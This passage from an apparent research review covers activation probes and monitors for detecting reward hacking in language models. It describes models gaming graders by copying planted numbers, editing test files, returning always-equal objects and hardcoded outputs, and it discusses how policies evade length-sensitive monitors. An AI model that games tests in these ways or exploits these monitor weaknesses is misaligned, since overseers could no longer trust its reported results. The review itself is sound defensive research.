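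*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task makes "love" always a noun or always a verb, while English allows both. The best strategy for the control is therefore pure memorisation, which makes the task nothing like language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task, less than 20 points below its accuracy on the real task. Selectivity would have ranked it the worst of the probes compared, although other tests had shown the opposite. The paper's explanation is that the representation may contain information about the labels even when they are random, so a high control score can come from the model's activations as well as from the probe.

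Tests of reward probes often need to control for the problem or the position in an answer. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether an activation copied from a model's written reasoning would help the model answer correctly without reasoning. Activations from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could score well by recognising the position alone. One control therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes did better than their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

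The same idea would work for a probe that predicts whether a coding attempt will pass its tests. A researcher could shuffle the pass and fail labels among attempts at the same problem and train a second probe on the shuffled labels. The second probe can still learn which problems are hard, so its AUROC shows how much of the first probe's score comes from problem difficulty alone.

### Beating a reader of the text

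A probe may pass all these tests by detecting something visible in the text. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence about the model's internal state only if it beats both the majority class and a classifier trained on the question's text, with the margin measured against the stronger of the two.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, compared probes for harmful requests with a text-classifier baseline. The training prompts came from XSTest, where safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words. For example, one prompt asks how to kill a Python process and another asks how to kill a person. The best text classifier, which used short sequences of characters, scored 0.728 AUROC, while probes on four models scored between 0.878 and 0.931.

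On prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench, the text classifier scored 0.640 and the probes scored between 0.669 and 0.840. The Llama-3.1-8B probe's lead over the text classifier shrank from 0.18 to 0.03. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that OR-Bench includes because they sound dangerous. So the probes partly detect how harmful a request sounds, and their advantage over the text classifier depends on the test set.

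The baseline also has to be strong. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) tried to predict when models would be swayed by misleading shortcuts in physics questions. A prompted language-model judge had an AUROC of only 0.48, while nine simple features from one run of the monitored model, none of them activations, together reached 0.70. A probe with an AUROC of 0.65 would look useful if it were compared only with the judge, even though the nine features predict better. For one model, Llama, the best layer for a probe was layer 0, which holds the word embeddings before any processing, so that probe was detecting vocabulary.

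A text baseline can outperform a probe. In *Before the Choice*, a baseline that used seven features of the prompt and the model's observed choice had a paired accuracy of 0.195, compared with 0.020 for the probe.

Requests with misleading wording are a harder test. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used probes on Llama 3.1 8B to identify which capabilities a request calls for, and tested them on 220 requests whose wording pointed to the wrong answer. The probes identified the capability the wording was meant to disguise 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for two text classifiers.

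A probe applied after the model has started writing should be compared with a baseline that is given the same text. *Why2Speak* (2026) found that probes predicting a model's decision to intervene barely beat a text classifier before the model reasoned, but clearly beat it afterwards. The classifier was trained only on the prompt, so the result shows that the decision became easier to predict during the reasoning, but not that a probe would predict it better than a monitor that reads the reasoning.

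### A probe that scored 0.998 and added nothing

A small 2026 experiment on reward hacking shows how much this baseline can matter. The experimenter used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-0.5B to evaluate arithmetic expressions. A bug planted in the grader made it accept both the correct answer and the number obtained by treating every minus sign as a plus. For 20 − 5 + 3, it would accept both 18 and 28.

At first the model never found the bug, so training had nothing to reinforce. The experimenter then put the wrong number in the prompt as the result of "a previous attempt", added a worked example that copied such a number, and lengthened the expressions to eight terms. Within about five training steps, the model copied the number every time and its true accuracy fell from 64% to zero.

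The probes were logistic regressions, one per layer, trained to distinguish hacked answers from honest ones. No prompt appeared in both the training and test sets.

| Detector | Result |
|---|---|
| Probe averaging over the tokens of the answer | AUC 0.998 |
| Probe on the last token of the prompt, before any answer | AUC 0.565 |
| Same kind of probe trained on shuffled labels | AUC 0.54 |
| Size of the number in the answer | AUC 0.98 |
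| Model's own output probability | AUC 0.91 |
| Checking whether the answer matches the number in the prompt | 100% correct |

The probe easily passes the shuffled-label test, so it has learned a real pattern, but a one-line string comparison does the same job perfectly. Before the model starts to answer, when a warning would be most useful, the probe is hardly better than guessing. A probe on the first few tokens of the answer scored 0.996, but it doesn't give an early warning either, because a hacked answer is only a few tokens long and those tokens contain the copied number.

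The experimenter then tried to produce a hack that would be harder to spot by requiring at least four lines of working. The model did the arithmetic instead of writing fake steps that ended with the planted number, and its accuracy rose from 78% to 91%. The hack rate stayed at zero apart from one brief rise to 6%. The experiment therefore never tested a probe on a disguised hack, where a probe might have been useful.

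The experiment used one very small model on a toy task, with a single run of each training set-up, and the hack appeared only after the experimenter had demonstrated it. The result supports only the narrow conclusion that a probe has to outperform a program that can recompute the right answer, which it couldn't do here, and many of the tasks people give language models can't be checked by such a program.

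### Holding up on new topics, prompts and models

The next test is to run the probe on data that differs from its training data. A probe that has learned a shortcut will usually do worse, though the size of the drop varies. The preference probe of Gilg and colleagues performed almost as well on unseen topics. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes on textbook-style medical questions to predict whether a model's answer would be correct. Their AUROC fell by an average of 0.095 on questions written in three other styles, and fell most on note-style text.

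Moving a probe to a different model is harder, because its weights refer to particular entries of one model's activations. But developers often make new models by training an existing one further, and an old probe may still work on these. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models (models trained only to predict text) and applied them unchanged to a chat model and a reasoning model derived from each. The reasoning models were made by distillation, here further training on about 800,000 examples produced with DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model.

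On XSTest, the probes' AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.010 on the distilled models and by −0.006 to +0.027 on the chat models. On OR-Bench, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053. AUROC fell by at most 0.015, even though the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees.

The old probes lost less separation than a simple calculation suggests they should have. If safe and unsafe prompts form two round clouds of equal spread, and the direction between them rotates by an angle θ, the old probe keeps a share cos θ of the separation a new probe could achieve, which is 87% at 30 degrees. On the distilled models, the angles predicted shares of 82% to 86%, but the probes kept 88% to 98%.

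A likely reason is that the score w·h + b doesn't change when an activation moves at right angles to w. Lee and Kondor make the more general point that, for any set of linear probes, activations can move in some directions without changing any probe's score. They add that for a probe to transfer between two models, the models only have to match in the remaining directions.

These successors all came from Qwen and Llama models, and all the reasoning models were made with one distillation recipe. Tsatsos left out models trained by reinforcement learning alone because the available ones had hardly changed from their base models. So the results don't establish how heavier reinforcement learning affects a probe, especially when the probe itself supplies the reward.

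Unrelated models may not even have activations of the same length. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* gets around this by describing each text through its similarity to a fixed set of reference texts, called anchors. The method joins a text's activations from all layers into one long list g(x) and computes, for each anchor a,

angle = arccos( g(x)·g(a) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(a)‖) )

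With 300 anchors, every model, regardless of its size, represents a text as 300 angles. A probe trained on one model's angles can then score another model's angles. This requires one pass over the anchors with the new model, but no new labelled examples.

After transfer to another model, the probes kept on average at least 85% of their above-chance AUROC, but this varied widely by dataset. For picking out the correct option in multiple-choice questions, AUROC barely changed on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge (0.962 to 0.959), but fell from 0.891 to 0.725 on TruthfulQA, keeping only 58% of its above-chance performance. For detecting unsafe replies to BeaverTails prompts, it fell from 0.949 to 0.864, even though the researchers picked the source probe that worked best on other models. Some transfers failed although a new probe trained on the target model worked well. A poor result can therefore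 mean that the two models arrange the information differently, and a team that wants to reuse a probe still needs some labelled cases from the new model to check whether it works there.

### Following changes in behaviour

Tsatsos's labels show which requests a well-behaved model should refuse, rather than which ones the models did refuse, so the probes could pass every test so far without predicting anything about behaviour.

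It is often hard to tell whether a probe tracks the correct answer or the model's own answer. If a model answers 95% of questions correctly, a probe that perfectly identifies the correct answer will match the model's answer 95% of the time, even if it detects nothing about what the model is about to say. The two targets differ only when the model is wrong. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined such mistakes in a task where a model had to report a value from a prompt containing competing variables. On trials where the model gave the wrong value, a linear probe on its final layer still picked the right one 73.9% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance. The probe therefore failed to predict the model's answer on most of these trials.

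A direct test holds the task fixed and changes what the model does. A persona prompt can do this. For example, the preference probe's ranking of harmful and benign requests reversed under an evil persona. But changing the persona also changes the prompt, so the probe may be responding to the instruction. Sampling many attempts at one prompt avoids this problem. If the model cheats in some attempts and not in others, a probe that separates them cannot be relying on the prompt, although it may still be relying on the words of the attempts.

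A readout that passes a test on one behaviour may not track others. For example, Zhou and Ackerman's fitted utilities predicted models' choices well but had no detectable effect on how hard the models worked. A score can also track behaviour closely without helping to cause it, because both may depend on something else in the model.

### Intervening on the direction

A model need not use the information a probe decodes. Suppose two entries of an activation are both 1 when a model is about to answer "True" and both 0 when it is about to answer "False", but later layers use only the first. A probe on either entry would predict every answer, so accuracy alone can't show which one the model uses. If a researcher sets the second entry to zero, a probe that relies on it stops working, but the model's answers don't change.

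In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemma-2-9B to answer deceptively when asked whether factual statements were true. They took a direction that separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98 and removed it from the activations at one layer. This changed 18.1% of the answers, so the model evidently uses the direction, although most answers stayed the same without it.

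They then used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features, and ranked the features once by how closely each feature's direction lined up with the probe's and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to small changes in the feature. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings. Finally, they removed different sets of 16 features and recorded the effect on the answers and the probe's score.

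| The 16 features removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute most to the score, counting how strongly each is active | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the best-aligned features changed the probe's score about three times as much as removing the features high in both rankings, but changed half as many answers. So a large change in a probe's score can come with a small change in behaviour. The first row shows that a probe can still help find features that affect behaviour, if the researcher also accounts for how active they are.

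The usual alternative explanation for such effects is that the intervention damaged the model, as it was when Xu and colleagues zeroed their "value neurons". Damage is unlikely here, because the model kept giving valid "True" or "False" answers and removing random features had almost no effect. But removing the features lowered accuracy from 40% to 33% rather than making the model honest. Of 90 changed answers, 86 went from "True" to "False", so the features apparently push the model towards saying "True", whatever the facts. The experiment covers one model and one layer.

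A probe's accuracy can overstate or understate how much its direction influences the model's behaviour. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that relations between broader and narrower concepts were often readable in Qwen3 14B, but that the directions had only weak control over the words the model predicted. In two Llama models, both readability and control were fairly good. In Didenko and colleagues' sacred and secular dilemmas, the probe for Gemma was 93.3% accurate, and adding the corresponding direction to the activations reversed half of the choices. The probe for Qwen3-8B was only 71.7% accurate, yet the same intervention reversed every choice.

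The Qwen3 result should be interpreted cautiously, because the effect was already strongest in the embedding layer. A change there passes through the entire network, so it may disrupt the model's understanding of the dilemma rather than alter a value. Didenko and colleagues had set aside 40 dilemmas on which all the models agreed, but did not use them to check whether the effect was specific.

Researchers can also use interventions to choose which model components a detector measures. Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Tokens*, forecast elections by giving models descriptions of voters and measuring components associated with each party. They first used probes to find candidate components, then reversed each component's contribution to the residual stream by subtracting 2m·v where the component had added m·v. They kept a component only if this reversal typically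 lowered the probability that the model would name the associated party.

Even a successful intervention does not establish what a direction normally does in the model. Adding a direction tests whether it can change behaviour, and removing it tests whether the model needs it. Gemma's preference direction passed only the first test. Adding a direction at high strength can also produce activations that never occur in ordinary use.

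### Ranking and calibration

A probe can pass all six tests and still be poorly calibrated. A probe is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the answers it scores 0.8 are correct. AUROC doesn't measure calibration because it depends only on the order of the scores.

Suppose a probe scores 100 answers at 0.8, of which 60 are correct, and another 100 at 0.3, of which 20 are correct. Its AUROC is 0.71. Expected calibration error, the usual measure of miscalibration, groups answers by score and averages the gaps between predicted and observed frequencies, weighted by group size. Here the gaps are 0.2 and 0.1, so the error is 0.15. Replacing the scores with 0.6 and 0.2 reduces the error to zero and leaves the AUROC at 0.71. A probe that gave every answer the overall success rate, 0.4, would also be perfectly calibrated, but it couldn't rank the answers.

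Training on balanced classes is a common cause of miscalibration. Suppose half the training examples are reward hacks, and the probe is calibrated on that mixture. A score of 0.8 then means odds of 4 to 1 that an attempt is a hack. If only 1% of attempts in real use are hacks, multiplying those odds by 1/99 gives a chance of about 4%. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) treats its probes' outputs purely as scores for this reason, and reports no calibration error.

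A probe can also lose its calibration in a new setting even if it still ranks examples well. Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*, trained probes to predict from the prompt how often a model would solve a mathematics problem. They used 3,000 problems in ten languages, with five attempts at each. Probes trained in English still ranked problems usefully in other languages, but their scores no longer matched the success rates. Spreading the same amount of training data over all ten languages cut the calibration error by 38% to 69%, depending on the model.

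The scale of the scores matters here because Paganelli and colleagues used them to decide which model should answer each question. Their system picks the model with the highest value of

predicted chance of success − λ × cost

where λ sets how much the user cares about cost. If one model's probe is overconfident, that model will get too many questions, even if the probe ranks them perfectly. With the multilingual probes, the system had a 0.7% higher success rate than always using the model with the best average, at an estimated 13% lower cost.

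Platt scaling is a standard way to calibrate a probe's score s. It fits two numbers, a and c, on fresh labelled examples so that σ(a·s + c) matches the observed frequencies. The fit can become inaccurate when the texts change, as thresholds do. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

Platt scaling with a positive a also can't improve the order of the scores, and a monitor often depends on how the cases it should catch rank against the highest-scoring harmless ones, which AUROC hardly reflects. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tested monitors for language-model agents. One had an AUROC of 0.957 but caught only 64% of the cases it was meant to catch when its threshold was set to keep false alarms within 5%. On a second dataset, it caught 72% at the same limit. Using more of the data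 to set the threshold there didn't solve the problem, because too many harmless cases scored as high as the ones it was meant to catch.

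## Watching for reward hacking while the model writes

A monitor for reward hacking applies a probe to a model's activations as the model writes. For each new token, the monitor computes a score, pools it with the earlier scores and compares the result with a threshold. If the result is above the threshold, the system can log the run for later study, send it to a reviewer or stop the model before it finishes.

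### Alarms partway through a text

Developers usually measure a probe's false-positive rate on finished texts, but a live monitor can raise a false alarm at any token. Suppose a monitor averages the token scores so far and stops the model when the average first crosses 0.5. An honest coding agent begins by discussing how the tests work, so its average would reach 0.6 before settling at 0.2. The monitor would interrupt this run, but the rate measured on finished texts would not count the error because the final average is below the threshold.

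Rules whose scores can't fall, such as maximum pooling, avoid this problem. Jiang and colleagues average the eight highest token scores so far. Another such rule raises an alarm once 20 tokens have scored above a cut-off.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that mean-pooled and last-token probes were highly sensitive to response length, and that policies easily evaded them as responses grew longer during training.

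### Three detectors and their labels

Three detectors from 2026 follow this general procedure but differ in what they count as a positive example. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao) describes the first. Jiang and colleagues built the second, HACKTRACE. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu) describes the third, Representational Effective Theory (RET).

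| Detector | Input | Meaning of a positive label | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilhelm and colleagues | Sparse-autoencoder features from four layers | A variant fine-tuned to hack wrote the text | F1 of 0.76 to 0.96 against GPT-4o's verdicts |
| Jiang and colleagues | Activations, plus features of the final files | The final files contain a shortcut, whether or not it worked | AUC of 0.997 among attempts at the same problem |
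| Ustaomeroglu and Qu | One layer's activations for the whole text so far | The passage adopts or carries out an exploit | AUROC of 0.995 for single tokens |

The results can't be ranked against one another. An F1 score depends on the threshold and on how common hacks are, and distinguishing hacking tokens from ordinary ones is a different task from distinguishing between two attempts at the same problem.

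### Labels that record which model wrote the text

Wilhelm and colleagues fine-tuned two variants each of Falcon3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, one on School of Reward Hacks and the other on ordinary instructions. School of Reward Hacks is a dataset of answers that exploit flaws in how a task is scored. For each of the last four layers, a sparse autoencoder turned the activations into features, and a logistic regression used those features to estimate the chance that each token came from the hacking variant. The monitor averages these estimates over the tokens and then over the layers. If the layer averages are 0.6, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.5, the score is 0.55, which is above the threshold of 0.5.

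They tested the monitor on further variants that they had not used to train the probe. Hacking examples made up between 5% and 90% of these variants' training data. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was a hack. For the 5% variants, the monitor's F1 against these judgments was 0.91 on Falcon, 0.76 on Llama and 0.90 on Qwen. For the variants trained only on hacking examples, it was 0.90, 0.96 and 0.78, respectively.

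With these labels, the probe may merely tell the two variants apart, as discussed earlier. The monitor's average score rose with the share of hacking data, but a detector of writing style could produce the same pattern. The comparison with GPT-4o is better evidence because it concerns individual answers. But if 80% of a variant's answers are hacks, a monitor that flags everything has an F1 of 0.89, so the monitor's F1 scores should be compared with that baseline.

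The timing of the signal differed between models. When the models reasoned before answering, scores on Llama peaked early in the reasoning and then declined, while scores on Qwen rose towards the end. On Falcon, scores rose late in variants with little hacking data and stayed more even in the others. A monitor that decided after the first quarter of the reasoning would therefore suit Llama better than Qwen.

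Overall scores were also higher when the model reasoned than when it answered directly in the 5% and 10% variants of Llama and Falcon, but not in the ordinary variants. Wilhelm and colleagues describe this as a correlation, and it doesn't show that reasoning makes a model hack more.

### Labels that record what is in the files

Jiang and colleagues collected all their data from one model, Qwen3-8B, which avoided the problem of telling variants apart. They released 173,561 attempts at programming-contest problems, each with up to three rounds of writing code and seeing test results. The model could edit the test file in some attempts, but the file was read-only in the rest. GPT-5.4 judged most attempts from the final files and the test results, and a rule marked the others as honest. A second model agreed with GPT-5.4 on 95.9% of a large sample.

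The prompts encouraged cheating. One told the model to make the tests pass "BY ANY MEANS NECESSARY", and the read-only version said that printing the expected outputs counted as success. When the researchers removed that statement from the read-only prompt, the share of shortcuts fell from 22% to 0.9%. But when the tests were editable, removing "BY ANY MEANS NECESSARY" made little difference, and the model still took a shortcut in 19.5% of attempts. Permission to edit the tests, with passing them as the only stated goal, was apparently enough to lead the model to take shortcuts.

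### Attempts and successful exploits

Labelling only successful shortcuts as positive, rather than all attempted ones, can reverse what a detector learns. In the training data with editable tests, 11,003 attempts took a shortcut, but only 294 of them passed the visible tests while failing the hidden ones. Labelling only those 294 as positive would train the detector to treat the other 97% of shortcuts as harmless.

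Jiang and colleagues trained seven detectors on each kind of label and tested whether they ranked shortcuts above honest attempts at the same problem. Detectors trained on labels for attempts had AUCs between 0.95 and 0.998. Those trained on labels for successes had AUCs between 0.13 and 0.65, and six of the seven fell below 0.5, so they tended to score shortcuts as less suspicious than honest attempts. With read-only tests, where 79% of the training shortcuts succeeded, the choice of label mattered much less.

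A developer who wants to know how much of a model's reward is undeserved still needs labels for successful exploits. When the tests were editable, detectors trained on attempted exploits scored 0.68 to 0.82 at identifying successful ones, and most detectors trained on successful exploits did better. But the test set had only 333 successful exploits, and 80% of them came from three problems.

### What the activations add

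The within-problem AUC compares only attempts at the same problem, so a detector can't raise it by recognising which problems the model tends to cheat on. The probe that averages the eight highest token scores reached 0.987 on this measure. A logistic regression on 22 simple features of the final files, such as whether test cases had disappeared, reached 0.985 without using activations.

The two methods make different mistakes. The file features did better with editable tests (0.991 against 0.981), and the probe did better with read-only ones (0.997 against 0.973). Combining both scores with those of two other activation readouts gave 0.997 and caught 99% of shortcuts at a 1% false-positive rate. The combination took about 8 milliseconds, a third of the time Qwen3-8B needs to write one token.

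Some probes need more computing power because they run the model again. They add the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and the answer "Yes" to the finished work, then read the activation at the last token. These probes scored 0.990 to 0.993 and took 31 to 33 milliseconds. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) recommends prompting before probing when there is computing power to spare, because such probes need less training data and generalise well. It found that probes on sparse-autoencoder features beat probes on raw activations when there isn't computing power to spare.

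The activations are most useful before the model finishes writing the files. After three-quarters of the final turn, the eight-token probe had an AUC of 0.949, compared with 0.902 for the truthfulness question. On read-only problems, the probe reached only 0.716 after a quarter of the turn. Jiang and colleagues replayed finished attempts and cut them off at fixed fractions, so the results don't show that the probe would raise an alarm before the model took the shortcut.

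The detectors were less reliable on unfamiliar shortcuts. When the training data contained no test tampering, the AUC for detecting it was 0.76 to 0.82. In a different coding environment, a probe with attention pooling scored 0.917, but the eight-token probe, which had performed best on the original data, scored 0.634.

### Using the detector as a penalty

Jiang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO in the read-only environment, with the prompt that permits shortcuts. The reward was

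R − λψ

where R is 1 if the visible tests pass and 0 otherwise, ψ is the monitor's score between 0 and 1, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Without a penalty, 82% to 91% of the solutions that passed the tests cheated. With λ at 2 or 10, only 1% to 5% did. The share of all attempts that passed honestly rose from between 5% and 8% to between 27% and 32%, so the penalty didn't just make the model give up. A 14-billion-parameter model showed a similar drop in cheating, from 96% to 4%.

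A small penalty doesn't work even if the detector is perfect. If ψ is 1 for a shortcut and 0 for honest work, a passing shortcut earns 0.5 when λ is 0.5, while an honest failure earns 0. Training therefore still favours the shortcut, and in the experiment 81% of passing solutions used shortcuts, about as many as without a penalty. When λ is 2, the same shortcut earns −1, less than an honest failure. A large penalty can also fail if the policy learns to evade the detector, as it did when the detector was based on the words in the code.

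### Preparing a monitor before the behaviour appears

Both of these detectors learned from models that were already hacking. Ustaomeroglu and Qu wanted a monitor ready before a model started hacking. They gave their base model, GPT-OSS-20B, programming problems whose test system had three known flaws. For example, a solution could pass by returning an object that compares as equal to any expected answer. The prompt described the flaws and told the model not to exploit them. The base model exploited a flaw in 5 of 1,995 responses. After reinforcement learning in this environment, a later version did so in about half of its responses.

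To build the monitor, they had Claude Sonnet 5 write about 1,000 examples of reasoning and code. About half showed an exploit being carried out, a quarter showed one being considered and rejected, and a quarter never mentioned exploits. They ran these texts through the base model and saved the activations from layer 11.

A linear probe scores each token's activation separately. RET instead uses a small transformer to compress all the activations up to token t into a list of 128 numbers, zₜ. A second network, T, predicts the next list from the current one. Training minimises

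‖T(zₜ) − zₜ₊₁‖₁ + 0.1 × (classification loss)

averaged over tokens. The first term is the prediction error, added up over the 128 numbers, and it encourages the list to keep whatever helps to predict how the model's internal state will develop. The second term trains the first of the 128 numbers to indicate hacking.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu then applied the unchanged monitor to the later version's own responses. It separated hacking tokens from others with an AUROC of 0.995. When set to raise an alarm once 20 tokens had scored above 0.7, it flagged all 278 hacked responses and 14 of the 275 others.

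Ten of those 14 false positives contained reasoning about exploits. In one, the model settled on the always-equal trick but stopped before writing any code, so the labelling rules, which check only the final answer, did not flag it. In others, the model considered an exploit and then rejected it.

The token test left out passages where the model merely considers a hack, which are probably the hardest to classify. The training examples showed the same three exploits that the later model used, so the test covers only hacks that a developer has anticipated. The researchers chose the alarm rule after looking at the later model's responses, although the AUROC doesn't depend on that choice.

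The monitor could have performed worse because its training text came from another model, or because reinforcement learning had since altered the model it was monitoring. When the researchers trained monitors with and without each of these differences, all of them caught every hacked response and had similar numbers of false alarms. This result is encouraging, given Kirch and colleagues' warning about off-policy training text, but it comes from one small update to the model and one random seed.

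### How much better than a linear probe?

RET detected hacking better than a linear probe trained on the same texts and activations, for both single tokens and whole responses. It also has far more weights. Going by its stated dimensions, its transformer has roughly 100 million, while a linear probe on this model has 2,880.

RET's advantage was smaller when Ustaomeroglu and Qu used the detectors to change behaviour. Whenever a token's score exceeded 0.5, they shifted its activation in the direction that lowered the score. On 64 problems, steering with RET cut detected hacking from 37.5% to zero. The model still solved the 12 problems it had solved honestly before, plus two more, but more responses ended without any code. Steering with the linear probe at the same strength also removed all detected hacking, and the model solved the same number of problems. RET did better only at higher strengths,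 where it preserved more correct solutions.

In training, they lowered the reward for tokens that the monitor flagged and gave heavily flagged responses no bonus for passing the tests. Hacking stayed near zero in three runs, each twice as long as the original training. The trained models also solved more held-out problems honestly than either the base model or models trained without a monitor. A linear probe worked about as well as RET. With either detector, adding the score to the training loss was less reliable than changing the reward.

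I think this makes the linear probe the sensible first choice for training. RET's better detection could matter in longer runs or with subtler hacks, but these experiments couldn't show that benefit because both methods removed nearly all the hacking.

### How many alarms are right

As noted earlier, even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms when hacking is rare. If a share p of runs contain a hack, and the detector catches a share d of the hacks and flags a share f of the honest runs, then

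share of alarms that are right = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Under the neutral read-only prompt, 0.9% of attempts used shortcuts. At that rate, 100,000 runs would include 900 hacks and 99,100 honest runs, and a detector that catches 95% of hacks would catch 855 of them.

| False-positive rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 855 | 4,955 | 15% |
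| 1% | 855 | 991 | 46% |
| 0.1% | 855 | 99 | 90% |

Whether 46% precision is good enough depends on how the alarm is used. It works very well for directing a reviewer's time, since a reviewer who reads the 1,846 flagged runs will find 855 hacks, compared with about 17 in the same number of random runs. But a system that stops every flagged run would interrupt more honest runs than hacks.

RET's false-positive rate was 5.1% on a test set in which half the responses were hacks, so 95% of its alarms were correct. If only 0.9% of responses were hacks and the error rates stayed the same, about 15% of its alarms would be correct. This problem can disappear during training, because hacking may be the usual behaviour. If the model cheats in 85% of runs, 99% of alarms are correct even with a 5% false-positive rate.

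The false-positive rate also changes with the setting. Jiang and colleagues set their eight-token probe's threshold to flag 1% of honest attempts on the main test set. Without the wording that encouraged shortcuts, the same threshold flagged 0.1% of honest attempts when the tests were read-only and 3.0% when they were editable. On the read-only problems, the probe caught 73% of the 37 shortcuts, so nearly nine in ten alarms were right, compared with 46% in the example. This is only a rough estimate because there were so few shortcuts.

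### When a judge or a simple check is better

The main alternative to a probe is a judge, a language model prompted to read a run and decide whether it cheated. A judge needs no training examples, and a developer can rewrite its prompt to look for a new kind of cheating. It can also explain its verdict to a reviewer, and it works on models whose activations are unavailable. For a few hundred runs, I would start with a judge. All three detectors above relied on language models for labels or training text, so a probe often depends on a judge anyway.

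A weak model can be an unreliable judge, however. When Jiang and colleagues prompted Qwen3-8B to detect shortcuts, its AUC was 0.995 when the tests were read-only but 0.672 when they were editable.

Judges also rely on what the model writes about its own actions. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) discusses judges' results on Terminal-Wrench, a set of recorded runs by agents working at a command line. At a 5% false-positive rate, the judges caught 82% of hacks when they could see the agent's reasoning and the prompt that had told it to hack. They caught 62% after the benchmark's makers removed that prompt and rewrote explicit references to hacking, and 44% when only commands and their outputs remained.

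A probe on the agents' activations might help when the text is uninformative or the model is hiding its intentions, but this experiment didn't test one. Belenky and colleagues instead trained a text-reading network of 14 million parameters and fitted a linear classifier to its output. At the same false-positive rate, the classifier caught 83% of hacks in a cleaned version of the data, while a judge caught 71%. However, the classifier had the advantage of being trained on runs from the same benchmark, and it relied on the agent's reasoning even more than the judges did. A version trained without the reasoning caught only 23%.

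Checking the output directly is best when a hack leaves a definite trace. When the model could edit the tests, Jiang and colleagues got a within-problem AUC of 0.920 by checking whether the test file had changed. Making the file read-only prevents that kind of cheating. In the arithmetic experiment in *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, comparing the answer with a number in the prompt caught every hack.

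Rule-based checks find only the exploits their designers thought of. In one of Ustaomeroglu and Qu's steered runs, the model wrote a program that ignored its input and returned stored answers in the order of the tests. The program passed the tests, and the rules for the three known exploits didn't flag it.

Probes are most useful when there are too many runs for a judge to read, when the system has to act before the model finishes, or when examples convey the behaviour better than a written description does.

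### Using a probe to decide what a judge reads

Developers can also combine the two, with a probe scoring every run and a judge reading only the ones the probe flags. Suppose the probe has the 5% false-positive rate from the example above, and the judge recognises 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 2% of honest runs. If their mistakes are independent, the results for 100,000 runs are:

| Method | Runs the judge reads | Hacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
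|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 0 | 855 | 4,955 | 15% |
| Judge alone | 100,000 | 810 | 1,982 | 29% |
| Probe, then judge | 5,810 | 770 | 99 | 89% |

Belenky and colleagues estimate that a judge's verdict costs roughly one cent per run. At that price, judging every run would cost about $1,000, compared with $58 for only the flagged runs.

The assumption of independence is optimistic. The probe and the judge may both wrongly flag an honest run in which the model discusses an exploit and rejects it, and combining them would then raise more false alarms than the table shows.

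Results from misuse detection suggest that the approach works in practice. Anthropic found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, with almost no extra computation, and that they worked well as the first of two stages. Kramár and colleagues built a cascade in which a probe passes some prompts to a language model. One version had a lower error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Sending more prompts to the language model increased the error beyond a certain point. However, the margins of uncertainty were wide, and both studies looked for harmful requests rather than reward hacking.

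If the judge reads only flagged runs, it never sees the hacks that the probe misses. A developer can estimate how many there are by also sending the judge a random sample of unflagged runs. In the example, the probe misses 45 hacks among 94,190 unflagged runs, so a sample of 1,000 would contain at least one only about 38% of the time. Finding no hacks in the sample would therefore be weak evidence that the probe misses none.

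## Auditing what feedback has taught a model

A monitor checks one run at a time for a known kind of misbehaviour. An auditor has the more open-ended task of finding out what feedback has taught a model and whether any of it is unwanted. Unwanted lessons can come from the preference data, the reward model or the policy's own training, and researchers have built activation-based tools for auditing all three.

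### What a reward model can distinguish

A reward model's score doesn't show why one answer beat another. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two answers to a question about mitochondria, one short and correct, the other long and wrong. A reward model scored them 1.23 and −0.92, but it could have been responding to the error, the length or both.

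The MRMBench benchmark uses probes to find out which properties a reward model represents. The probes use the activation that the model converts into a reward, and each predicts one of six properties: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity or verbosity. Each task has about 10,000 to 15,000 training answers and 1,000 test answers. The easy version has two labels per property, and the hard version adds a middle one, such as "partially correct".

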